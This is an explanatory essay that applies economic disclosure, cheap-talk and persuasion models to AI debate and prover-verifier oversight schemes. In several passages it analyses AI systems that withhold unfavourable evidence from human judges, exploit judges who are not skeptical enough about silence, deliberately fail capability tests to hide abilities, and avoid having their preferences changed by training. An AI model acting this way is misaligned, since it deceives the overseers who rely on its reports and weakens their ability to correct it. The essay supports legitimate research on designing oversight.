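# Economic Models of Strategic Disclosure and Verification Applied to AI Debate

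## AI debate and the four kinds of communication game

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer. Two systems argue in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that honest arguments will win often enough for the systems to learn honesty. Whether they do depends partly on strategy. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a similar problem, in which an informed party with its own interests talks to a party who must act on what it hears. Their models, which include cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion games, give exact conditions under which the listener learns the truth.

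### A judge who cannot check the answer

Developers train language models partly by having people compare or score the models' outputs, then making the highly rated kind more likely. This method needs raters who can recognize a good answer, and for some work they are hard to find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The general problem, called scalable oversight, is how to use the abilities of AI systems to help people supervise those same systems.

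Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began by ranking tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest ones. On harder ones she cannot demonstrate success but knows it when she sees it, as with a robot doing a backflip. Beyond that, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for her to find. A second system could point the flaw out, but the alleged flaw might itself be a mistake, and so might the objection to it. Irving and colleagues followed this regress to its end and let two systems answer each other until a person can settle what is left of the dispute. The protocol has five steps:

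1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to favor whichever debater said the most useful true thing. This whole procedure takes place during training, and afterward a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without any debate.

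"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, in which each debater picks its strongest reply, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through should lose. A short exchange can therefore stand in for a tree of arguments far too large to read. In an idealized version with a computer program as judge, optimal debaters can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is far larger than the class of problems the judge could check from one written proof.

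The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They give some evidence for it but treat its truth in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can once neither can do better by changing strategy, and that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, will get close to that point. One of their worries is that a judge may believe whatever she already believed, in which case a debater who opens with a falsehood that suits her beliefs could be impossible to defeat. In a companion post, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving add that they have no theoretical guarantee that self-play will reach optimal play.

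The prover-verifier game is similar to debate but has one speaker instead of two. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, reward a strong network, the prover, whenever a weaker network, the verifier, answers "yes," and they reward the verifier for being right. The prover therefore helps when the true answer is yes and deceives when it is no, and the verifier can benefit only from messages it can check. The goal, taken from the theory of interactive proofs, is a protocol that is complete, meaning some prover can get every true claim accepted, and sound, meaning no prover can get a false one accepted. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models and found that making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy somewhat, a "legibility tax."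 *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into checkable form. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) includes debate as a variant of the game, in which two provers compete and the verifier judges between them.

### The vocabulary, from one example

Suppose an AI system reviews a piece of code and reports whether it is safe to deploy. A manager reads the report and either deploys the code or rejects it. Whether the code is safe is the *state*. The AI system, which knows the state, is the *speaker*, and the manager is the *judge*. Economists more often call them the "sender" and "receiver," the terms in the glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007).

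In this example, one code submission in three is safe. The judge earns 1 for a right decision (deploying safe code or rejecting unsafe code) and 0 for a wrong one, so she deploys if she thinks the code is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no report, she rejects everything and is right two times in three. The speaker always wants deployment, perhaps because its training rewarded accepted work. The numbers match a laboratory game in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019), which used an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. Receivers earned money for correctly guessing the color of a drawn ball, and senders earned money whenever the guess was red.

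*Bayesian updating* is the rule by which a report changes her belief. Suppose the speaker says "safe" about all of the safe code and half of the unsafe code. Out of six submissions, two are safe and four are unsafe, so she hears "safe" four times, twice truly and twice falsely. Hearing the word moves her from 1/3 to 1/2:

P(safe | "safe") = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

Had the speaker said "safe" about everything, the word would have left her at 1/3.

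The calculation takes the speaker's strategy as given, but the speaker chooses it with the judge's reaction in mind. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone, with beliefs that follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. The half-honest strategy is not part of an equilibrium, because if the judge deploys whenever she hears "safe," the speaker does better by also saying it about the remaining unsafe code. The judge then learns nothing from hearing it.

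*Commitment* is the ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it after the messages arrive. If something bound the speaker to the half-honest strategy, the judge could reasonably act on its reports. Judges can gain from commitment too. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier fixes its decision rule first and the problem arrives afterward, the equilibria of the prover-verifier game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. When the prover moves first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information, a failure they call "flood-the-zone." When both move at once, good protocols are equilibria, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover.

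### Four games about the same code

| Game | What the speaker can say | What the judge can check | Who commits | Result in the code example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Anything, whatever the state | Nothing | Nobody | She rejects everything and is right 2/3 of the time |
| Disclosure of hard evidence | A proof of safety if the code is safe; silence in either state | Whether the proof is genuine | Nobody | She is always right |
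| Persuasion with commitment | The true result of a test that the speaker chose in advance | The design of the test and its result | The speaker | She deploys 2/3 of all code and is right 2/3 of the time |
| Costly verification | Anything, whatever the state | The state itself, for a fee | The judge, if she can bind herself to an audit rule | She gains by auditing everything if an audit costs less than 1/3 |

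*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the first model of cheap talk. In it, a speaker privately knows a number and reveals only which of several ranges it lies in. The code reviewer can't reveal even that much, because it prefers the same decision in both states. It would send only the messages most likely to lead to deployment, so every message it uses must give the same chance of deployment. The judge's beliefs after these messages must average to 1/3, so at least one message leaves her belief at 1/3 or below. She rejects after that message, so she must also reject after all the others.

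Now suppose that safe code comes with a machine-checkable proof of safety and unsafe code does not. The speaker can withhold the proof but cannot forge it. When the code is safe, the speaker shows the proof to get the code deployed, so a judge who sees no proof can conclude that the code is unsafe. The judge is right every time, even though the speaker is as biased as before.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a persuasion game in which the speaker chooses a test before anyone knows the state and cannot distort or conceal the result. The code reviewer's best test is the half-honest rule, which passes all safe code and half of the unsafe code. A pass raises the judge's belief that the code is safe to exactly 1/2, so she deploys it. She ends up deploying two thirds of all code, although only one third is safe. Her decisions are no more accurate than they would be with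 no report, so the speaker gets the whole benefit of the communication.

With costly verification, the judge can learn the truth herself, for example by hiring an outside auditor. She is right two thirds of the time if she rejects everything and always right if she audits everything, and the difference is the 1/3 in the table. Occasional audits are harder to sustain. If the speaker reports honestly, each audit wastes money, so she stops auditing, and then the speaker gains by lying. A judge who can commit to auditing some fraction of reports and punishing the lies she catches avoids this problem, but she must pay to audit reports she expects to be true. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the human a similar choice about when to oversee an AI agent, and contrasts it with debate, where the human only judges.

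Fréchette and colleagues combined the first three games in one model. With probability ρ, the message follows a rule that the speaker announced in advance. Otherwise, the speaker sends whatever message it prefers after learning the state. At ρ = 0 the game is cheap talk or disclosure, depending on whether the speaker can lie, and at ρ = 1 it is persuasion. If the speaker can lie, it will call unsafe code "safe" whenever it gets to revise its message, even if the announced rule is honest. False reports of safety then make up a share (2/3)(1 − ρ) of all submissions, and true ones make up 1/3. The judge deploys only if 1/3 ≥ (2/3)(1 − ρ), which requires ρ ≥ 1/2, so no report can persuade her to deploy when ρ is lower.

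Hard evidence reverses the effect of commitment. The judge learns everything as long as ρ is below 2/3. Above that, the speaker can benefit from having promised to withhold good news, because silence then no longer proves that the news is bad. So as the speaker's commitment grows, the correlation between the judge's decisions and the state rises if she cannot check the speaker's claims and falls if she can. In the code example, commitment doesn't make her more accurate when she cannot check claims, because the speaker adjusts its rule until "safe" only just persuades her, and she is right 2/3 of the time at every level of ρ. When she can check them, she goes from always being right to being right 2/3 of the time at full commitment.

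In a laboratory experiment with 384 students, informativeness changed in both of the predicted directions. The theory predicts that the two kinds of message are equally informative under full commitment, but receivers learned more when senders could not lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment power.

A debate about the code would mix these games. The debaters' assertions are cheap talk. A quoted line of code is hard evidence if the judge can confirm the quotation, and running a test is costly verification. The judge's instructions are a commitment by the supervisor, if she keeps to them. Much depends on the hard evidence. Irving and colleagues noted that two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin.

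Their one formal experiment was close to a pure disclosure game. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. They could pick misleading pixels but could not forge any. From six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name its false digit beforehand, and 74.4% if the liar could adapt its claim during the game. The players searched for good moves against a fixed judge and were not trained to argue, so the experiment bears much more on the selection of evidence than on the central claim about refuting lies.

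### How economists came to AI debate

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, set out questions for economists in *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (August 1, 2025). The version on the website of its Alignment Project fund, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, lists cheap talk, verifiable disclosure, persuasion and delegation (letting the informed party choose the action) as promising sources of ideas. One question is how an AI system with its own objective would choose what to reveal in a debate, and under what assumptions debate protocols would then fail.

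Economists usually take the speaker's preferences as fixed, but a developer can change an AI system's preferences through training, in response to what the system did earlier. A system that knows this may want to avoid the change, and could then have reasons other than winning for what it says in a debate. UK AISI also asks whether a judge who knows that the speaker is trying to deceive her can still get more information out of it, for example by restricting the form of its messages.

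In February 2026, UK AISI announced 60 grants from more than 800 applications, and total funding of £27 million, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues, who work on information design and on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good result. Another went to Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak for a project on misalignment and trust between people and AI systems, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

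The first of these grants supported *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary framework published in September. In it, a designer commits to a rule, and an AI system with unknown preferences and abilities responds. The system can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot fake one it lacks. In the table's terms, this combines hard evidence with commitment by the judge, though the systems also act as well as report. In a stylized example, the designer tests a system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems are also less biased, she does as well as if she had known the system's capability and bias from the start. If more capable systems are more biased, she gains nothing from testing and can do no better than permit every system the same set of actions.

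## Unraveling: when silence gives the speaker away

In the code example, hard evidence let the judge learn everything, because she could treat a missing proof as a sign of unsafe code. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that the same inference works when there are many states and when the speaker can be vague as well as silent. Economists call this result unraveling. It is among their most favorable results for a judge who faces a single biased speaker, but it depends on assumptions that often fail for AI speakers.

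### Five grades

Suppose a piece of work has a quality grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The speaker knows the grade and can either show the judge a certificate of it or say nothing. The judge then estimates the grade, and the speaker's reward equals that estimate.

If every speaker stayed silent, the judge would estimate 3, the average. A speaker with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing the certificate. Once those speakers do, silence means a 1, 2 or 3, and the judge's estimate falls to 2. Now the speaker with a 3 gains by showing the certificate. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the speaker with a 2 discloses as well. Only the speaker with a 1 stays silent, so a judge who sees no certificate estimates 1.

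The proof does not depend on this sequence of adjustments. Suppose that in some equilibrium two or more grades stay silent. The judge's estimate after silence is an average of those grades, so a speaker with the highest of them would gain by disclosing. Therefore at most one grade can stay silent. That grade must be 1, because if only a higher grade were silent, a speaker with a 1 would stay silent too and be mistaken for it. In every equilibrium, the judge ends up with the correct grade.

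Grossman's version allows statements that are true but vague. A seller has a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers know he has counted them. He says, "There are at least six apples in the box." Buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Grossman chose a monopolist who will never meet his customers again, so that neither competition nor reputation could explain the seller's honesty.

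Milgrom's proof covers a salesman with many pieces of data. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and his commission rises with the amount the buyer purchases. He could always reveal everything, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But a rational buyer's estimates have the same average under every reporting strategy, so if they are never lower than the estimates she would form from all the data, they must be equal to them.

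In another possible outcome, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report she might receive, which is reasonable for a person holding a certificate. A neural network trained as a judge may not meet this requirement, because it learns to read certificates only if speakers sometimes show them. Anil and colleagues' verifier had a similar problem, since it could learn to ignore the prover when both moved at once.

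### What the argument assumes

Unraveling needs five premises:

1. The speaker's information comes with evidence that the judge can check.
2. The judge knows that the speaker holds this evidence.
3. Disclosure costs the speaker nothing.
4. The judge is skeptical, and reads silence or vagueness as the worst news consistent with it.
5. The judge knows which direction the speaker wants to push her, and better news always earns the speaker a better result.

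Grossman made clear that much information fails to meet the first of these. A doctor can prove where he went to medical school, but to show a patient what he has contributed to the study of ulcers, he might first have to teach her four years of medicine. He can quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can verify it. An AI system that knows more than its judge is often in the doctor's position. It may be able to offer a quotation, a passing test or a machine-checked proof. But if it says that a research plan is sound, that opinion is cheap talk unless the system can break it down into pieces the judge can check.

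Grossman's remedy for such cases is a warranty. Buyers cannot inspect how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down. If badly built cars break down more often, a seller can offer a full warranty in place of evidence, and buyers will suspect any seller who offers less. For an AI system, the equivalent is a reward that depends on something the overseer observes later, such as whether the system's code fails after deployment. This works only if the overseer observes the outcome in time to use it in training.

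A judge with limited attention can still guard against selective reporting. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favorable, and the buyer assumes that each unreported item is no better than the worst one reported, so she loses detail but isn't misled by the selection. A judge reading a short debate transcript could reason the same way if she knew how much evidence the debater had to choose from.

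That condition is hard to meet. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his main model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested making the number of items random and impossible to verify, but did not pursue the idea.

### A speaker who may have nothing to show

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing future earnings. In Dye's model, the manager may not have the information and cannot prove not having it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops the model further.

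Let the state be a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With probability q the speaker has evidence of the value, which it can show or withhold. Otherwise it has nothing to show. As before, its reward is the judge's estimate. The estimate after silence is some fixed number t, so a speaker with evidence discloses values above t and hides values below it. Silence then comes from two groups. A share 1 − q of all speakers have no evidence, and their average value is 1/2. A share qt have evidence of a value below t, and their average is t/2. The judge's estimate is the average over both groups:

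t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

At q = 3/4, the threshold is 1/3. Half of all speakers are then silent, and half of the silent ones are hiding evidence. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith proves that the equilibrium is unique for any continuous distribution of values, and that the speaker hides more as it becomes less likely to have evidence.

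| Chance that the speaker has evidence (q) | It hides values below (t) | Share of silent speakers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Unraveling returns as q approaches 1, but slowly. A speaker who has evidence 99 times in 100 still hides the worst eleventh of it. In the lecture slides *Module 4*, Jiang (2025) explains the mechanism as a "benefit of the doubt." Investors know that a silent manager may simply be uninformed, and managers with bad news take advantage of this. As a result, uninformed managers are undervalued. At q = 3/4, a speaker with no evidence has an average value of 1/2, but the judge rates it at 1/3.

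This is the premise most likely to fail for AI. Suppose an AI model reviews some code and reports no security flaw. It may not have looked carefully, it may have looked and found nothing, or it may have found a flaw and kept quiet. The overseer sees the same report in all three cases. In Dye's model she knows q, but a real overseer has to guess it. Her guess can go out of date with each new AI model.

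Guessing q wrong in either direction leads to errors. Suppose she believes that q is 3/4, but the model always has evidence. After silence she estimates 1/3, so the model hides every value below 1/3. Her estimate is then twice the true average of the hidden values, which is 1/6. If she instead assumes that the model always has evidence when it sometimes has none, she mistakes honest ignorance for hiding the lowest possible value. That may still be a good rule where the model could have found the evidence by looking harder, since it rewards looking. Where no evidence exists, the rule penalizes the model for a silence it could not avoid.

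Records of the model's work would help. If the overseer can see which files the model opened and which tests it ran, she can ask for the results of a particular test and learn a good deal from a refusal. Such records don't cover what the model knows from its training or works out without writing anything down.

Information from another source can also lead a silent speaker to disclose. Kwon's paper describes managers who stay quiet until investors independently learn some bad news, and then disclose that things are not as bad as investors fear. The late disclosure reveals that they had been withholding information. In the uniform example with q = 3/4, suppose a speaker has kept quiet about a value of 1/4, and the judge then learns from another source that the value is below 1/2. The threshold drops from 1/3 to 1/6, and the speaker now gains by disclosing. An independent test or a debate opponent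 could have this effect on an AI speaker.

Dye's speaker has one piece of evidence or none. An AI agent that can run any number of experiments has an unknown number of pieces, and then even a favorable disclosure can count against it. Antić and Pei's *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) models a chain of agents who learn about a state that is either high or low. Each agent sees one new signal and, with some probability, also receives the signals the previous agent passed on. Each wants the next agent to be optimistic and chooses which signals to pass on. Agents can hide signals but not forge them.

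In Dye's model, a speaker who is more likely to have evidence hides less of it. Antić and Pei find the reverse for communication along a chain of agents. As messages become more likely to get through, agents grow more selective, until they pass on only the most favorable kind of signal. This result holds for strict equilibria that satisfy either of two plausibility conditions, one on beliefs and one on behavior. Bad signals come in runs between the good ones, so an agent who reveals one more good signal also reveals that the history was longer and probably contained another run of hidden bad signals. When messages rarely get lost, these runs are long, and only a very good signal is worth revealing. The paper's examples are parents telling children that hard work pays and managers telling workers the same. A series of AI agents, each summarizing the results so far for the next, has a similar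 structure, but the result would carry over only if each agent gained from its successor's optimism.

### Judges who take silence at face value

Now suppose that the speaker always has evidence, but a share n of judges are naive and read silence as average. The others are skeptical. The speaker's reward is the mean of the judges' estimates, much as a model's training may average over many raters. With values uniform on [0,1], naive judges respond to silence with 1/2. Skeptical judges know that silent speakers have values below some threshold t, so they respond with t/2. A speaker exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

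t = n × 1/2 + (1 − n) × t/2, so t = n/(1 + n)

If half of the judges are naive, the speaker hides the bottom third of values, as Dye's speaker does at q = 3/4. The two formulas agree whenever n = √(1 − q), so the speaker hides as much when 10% of judges are naive as when there is a 1% chance that the speaker has no evidence. But Dye's judge is right on average about silent speakers, while the naive judges in the first example overrate them, valuing them at 1/2 when their average is 1/6.

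*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling in the laboratory with a game much like the five-grade example. A sender learned a number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Senders disclosed favorable numbers but withheld unfavorable ones, so the unraveling stopped partway. They had good reason to withhold, because many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how that sender expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average.

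A minority of naive judges can produce this pattern. Suppose speakers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, a third of judges are naive and read silence as a 3, and the rest correctly read it as 1.5. The mean estimate is then 2, so a speaker with a 2 gains nothing by showing its certificate. If more than a third of judges are naive, it strictly prefers silence.

Receivers' reliance on feedback is a bad sign for human oversight of AI. Experimenters can show receivers the number they failed to guess, but a person rating a model's answers rarely finds out what the model left out. If she doesn't penalize withholding enough, training will reward the model for it. Developers could give judges this feedback by having them practice on cases where the developers know what evidence the speaker had.

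Company managers also depart from the theory in the other direction. Smith notes that they often disclose bad news, and that Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), using a structural estimate, found more bad-news forecasts than voluntary disclosure models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candor, or fear lawsuits if the news comes out later. An AI speaker faces no comparable legal risk unless its developers check for withheld evidence afterward and penalize it.

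Disclosure costs also stop the unraveling. In the models of Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), which Smith sets out, disclosure costs the speaker a fixed amount c. A speaker at the threshold T earns the same from disclosing, T − c, as from staying silent, the average value below T. With uniform values that average is T/2, so T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth silent, and a cost of 1/2 or more keeps everyone silent. For a language model, the cost could be a penalty on long answers, or the accuracy it loses by making its solutions easy to check. Because the judge knows the threshold, she still interprets silence correctly on average, but she learns less.

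### Speakers who gain nothing from standing out

A judge can usefully assume the worst about a silent speaker only if she knows what the speaker considers bad news. Suppose that half of all speakers want a high estimate and half want a low one, and that the judge can't tell which kind a speaker is. Every speaker has evidence of the exact value and can show it or stay silent. The speakers who want a high estimate hide values below 1/2, and the others hide values above 1/2. The hidden values average 1/2, so a judge who hears nothing keeps her original estimate. Half of all evidence stays hidden, even though disclosure is free and the judge is fully rational.

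Assigning debaters opposite sides makes it public which answer each one wants the judge to accept, as long as they want to win. If a system has other aims, as Bergemann, Koh and Morris allow in their framework, its overseer may not know what it is trying to achieve by staying silent.

Even a speaker with a known direction may have no reason to reveal everything. In the five-grade example, a higher estimate always meant a higher reward. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies judges who choose from a finite set of actions, such as accepting or rejecting. Suppose the judge accepts a piece of work only if its expected grade is at least 4, and the speaker only wants acceptance. Speakers with a 3, 4 or 5 can all truthfully say "at least 3." The average of those grades is 4, so the judge accepts. A speaker with a 5 could prove it but would gain nothing. The judge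 accepts three fifths of all work, although with full information she would accept only two fifths.

Full disclosure is still an equilibrium here if the judge takes "at least 3" to mean exactly 3, but it is not the only one. Titova and Zhang show that an outcome in which each state leads to a single action is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. The speaker must do at least as well in every state as it would by revealing that state, and each action must be the judge's best response to knowing only that the state is one of those that lead to it. In the five-grade case, the speaker gets as much acceptance as it could by committing to a disclosure rule in advance. The earlier code example did not have this problem because, with only two states, the speaker could not get part of the unsafe code accepted without commitment.

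This matters for debate because the judge in the original protocol only picks a winner. A debater with overwhelming evidence gets the same reward as one with barely enough to win, so it has no reason to show how strong its evidence is. It does have a reason if the judge scores on a fine scale and the reward rises with the score.

In other settings, the speaker does worse by revealing everything. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a buyer (the speaker) who can prove how much she values a product before a monopolist (the judge) sets a price. If she proves her exact value, the monopolist charges that amount, and she gains nothing from the trade.

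With values uniform on [0,1], a silent buyer faces a price of 1/2 and gains 1/8 on average. She can do better with partial disclosure. Suppose each buyer proves only which range contains her value: 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, and so on down. The seller's best price for each range is then the bottom of that range. Every buyer trades, the average buyer's gain rises to 1/6, and the seller also earns more than under silence. Full disclosure, silence and this partial disclosure are all equilibria, because the seller can assume that a buyer who says anything unexpected has the highest value her statement allows.

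Ali and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the speaker never strictly gains from full revelation, and two further technical conditions hold, any pair of payoffs that a committed disclosure rule could produce can also arise, at least approximately, in an equilibrium without commitment. Under these conditions, hard evidence guarantees the judge very little. An AI system would be in the buyer's position if its overseer used everything the system revealed to set stricter terms, for instance by raising the required standard to match each ability the system demonstrated.

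With so many equilibria, the judge's interpretation of silence is open to dispute. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) argue that some interpretations are not believable. In their example, an incumbent politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing policy is right, each being equally likely, and can prove it or say nothing. A voter gets a payoff of 1 from electing the challenger who matches the right policy, 0 from electing the other challenger, and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. She therefore keeps the incumbent unless she learns which policy is right.

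In one equilibrium the voter always learns the state, but this requires her to treat silence as at least 90% likely to come from one particular state. The incumbent has the same reason to be silent in both states. He could announce, "It is in my interest to reveal nothing," and she would have no reason to infer anything more from it. Gieczewski and Titova reject an equilibrium if some group of speaker types could announce a joint change of strategy that they, and no other types, can and want to join, and that benefits them all when the judge interprets it correctly. In the incumbent's case, the only equilibrium that passes this test is the one in which he stays silent in both states.

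Their test does not always favor the speaker. In a second example, the speaker has either high or low quality, and also a second trait that lowers its payoff if revealed, whatever the trait turns out to be. On average the speaker would do best if all types revealed nothing. But high-quality speakers gain by proving their quality without revealing the other trait. In the equilibrium that survives the test, the judge learns the speaker's quality and nothing about the other trait.

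## Cheap talk: what a judge can learn from claims nobody can check

A judge can learn from a speaker's silence only if the speaker could have shown evidence. Often an AI system can offer only its opinion, and the judge must decide how far to believe claims the system could have made whatever the truth was. In the code example, the judge learned nothing from such claims because the speaker wanted deployment in both states. Crawford and Sobel studied a milder conflict. Their speaker wants a higher action than the judge does, but both want the action to rise with the state, and this shared interest allows the speaker to convey some information.

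### One speaker who wants a little more

Suppose a project needs a share ω of a budget, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An AI system knows ω, and a manager who doesn't know it chooses an amount a. She loses (a − ω)². The system loses (a − ω − b)², where b = 0.12, so its loss is smallest when she spends b more than the project needs.

If she took reports at face value, a system whose project needs 0.50 would report 0.62. If she subtracted 0.12 from every report, it would report 0.74. But rough claims can be credible where exact ones are not. Suppose the system says only "low" or "high," with the boundary at some state t. The manager responds with the midpoint of each range, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. For the boundary to hold, a system exactly at t must like the two responses equally, so its preferred amount, t + b, must lie halfway between them:

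t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = 1/2 − 2b

At b = 0.12 the boundary is 0.26. "Low" covers values from 0 to 0.26 and leads to spending of 0.13, while "high" covers values from 0.26 to 1 and leads to spending of 0.63. When the true value is 0.26, the system prefers spending of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both. Below the boundary it prefers 0.13 to 0.63, and above the boundary it prefers 0.63, so it never gains by using the wrong word.

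The same condition applies at every boundary when there are more ranges, or cells. If the cell below a boundary t has length ℓ and the next one has length ℓ′, the manager's responses are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. Setting t + b halfway between them gives

ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each cell is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. Low claims are more precise because they go against the system's interest. If there are N cells and the shortest has length ℓ₁, the lengths must add up to 1:

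Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The shortest cell must have positive length, so N is at most the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) < 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models playing this game revealed far more than the theory allows. It also calculates the cells for four levels of bias. The last row of the table follows from the same formula.

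| Bias b | Most cells possible | Cell lengths | Judge's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | From 0.023 up to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 |

Cleverer messages cannot get around these limits. Let a and a′ be any two amounts that the manager spends in equilibrium, with a′ the larger. Some state t separates the systems that prefer a from those that prefer a′, and there t + b is halfway between the two amounts. Only systems at or below t bring about a, so her estimate after their message cannot exceed t. Therefore a ≤ (a + a′)/2 − b, so a′ is at least 2b above a. Only a limited number of such amounts fit between 0 and 1. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under much more general preferences.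 Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem still stands.

The judge's distrust leaves the speaker worse off too. Its average loss is always b² more than hers, so at b = 0.12 it loses 0.0496, but it would lose only 0.0144 if she could learn the exact state. Before seeing the state, it would therefore choose to commit to honesty if it could. The judge would also do better to let the speaker choose the amount, which is the basic argument for delegation, because her loss would fall from 0.0352 to 0.0144.

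There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the judge learns nothing. She does best to ignore messages that have no connection to the state, and if she ignores them, the speaker has no reason to connect them to it. An equilibrium also exists for every number of cells between one and the maximum. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, before the speaker learns the state, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most cells. Neither can move there alone, so a speaker and a judge who learn by trial and error could stay at babbling.

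### Asking a second speaker

Suppose a second system also knows ω and also wants too much spending. The manager can ask both at once and believe the lower report. If one tells the truth, the other cannot raise the amount by exaggerating and has no reason to lower it, so both may as well be honest, and the manager learns the exact state.

When the biases run in opposite directions, the manager needs a stranger rule. Suppose one system wants 0.12 more than the project needs and reports 0.6, while the other wants 0.12 less and reports 0.5. If the project needs 0.5, the first system gains from its lie when the manager gives any amount between 0.5 and 0.74. If the project needs 0.6, the second gains from any amount between 0.36 and 0.6. The manager can deter both lies by responding to the disagreement with an amount outside 0.36 to 0.74, such as 0. But unless she has committed herself to giving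 0, she will do so only if she believes the project needs nothing, even though the systems reported 0.5 and 0.6.

Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, rejected such equilibria as implausible. He supposed that each speaker has a small chance of observing a random state instead of the true one. Conflicting reports can then result from honest error, and the judge's estimate has to change smoothly as the reports change, so at least one speaker gains by slightly distorting its report. Under this assumption, when the state is a single number, there is no equilibrium in which both speakers simply report what they observe. The two systems can also defeat the rule of believing the lower report by agreeing beforehand to exaggerate together.

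The result changes again when experts speak in turn. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) shows that a judge who hears two experts in sequence, once each, never learns everything they know. If both experts lean the same way, she gains nothing by hearing the second. If they lean in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, and an extended debate with rebuttals can lead to full revelation.

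Questions with several parts offer a more robust solution. Suppose the project needs both computing and staff. One system wants too much computing, the other wants too much staff, and neither has any other bias. If the manager asks the first system only about staff and the second only about computing, neither has any reason to lie.

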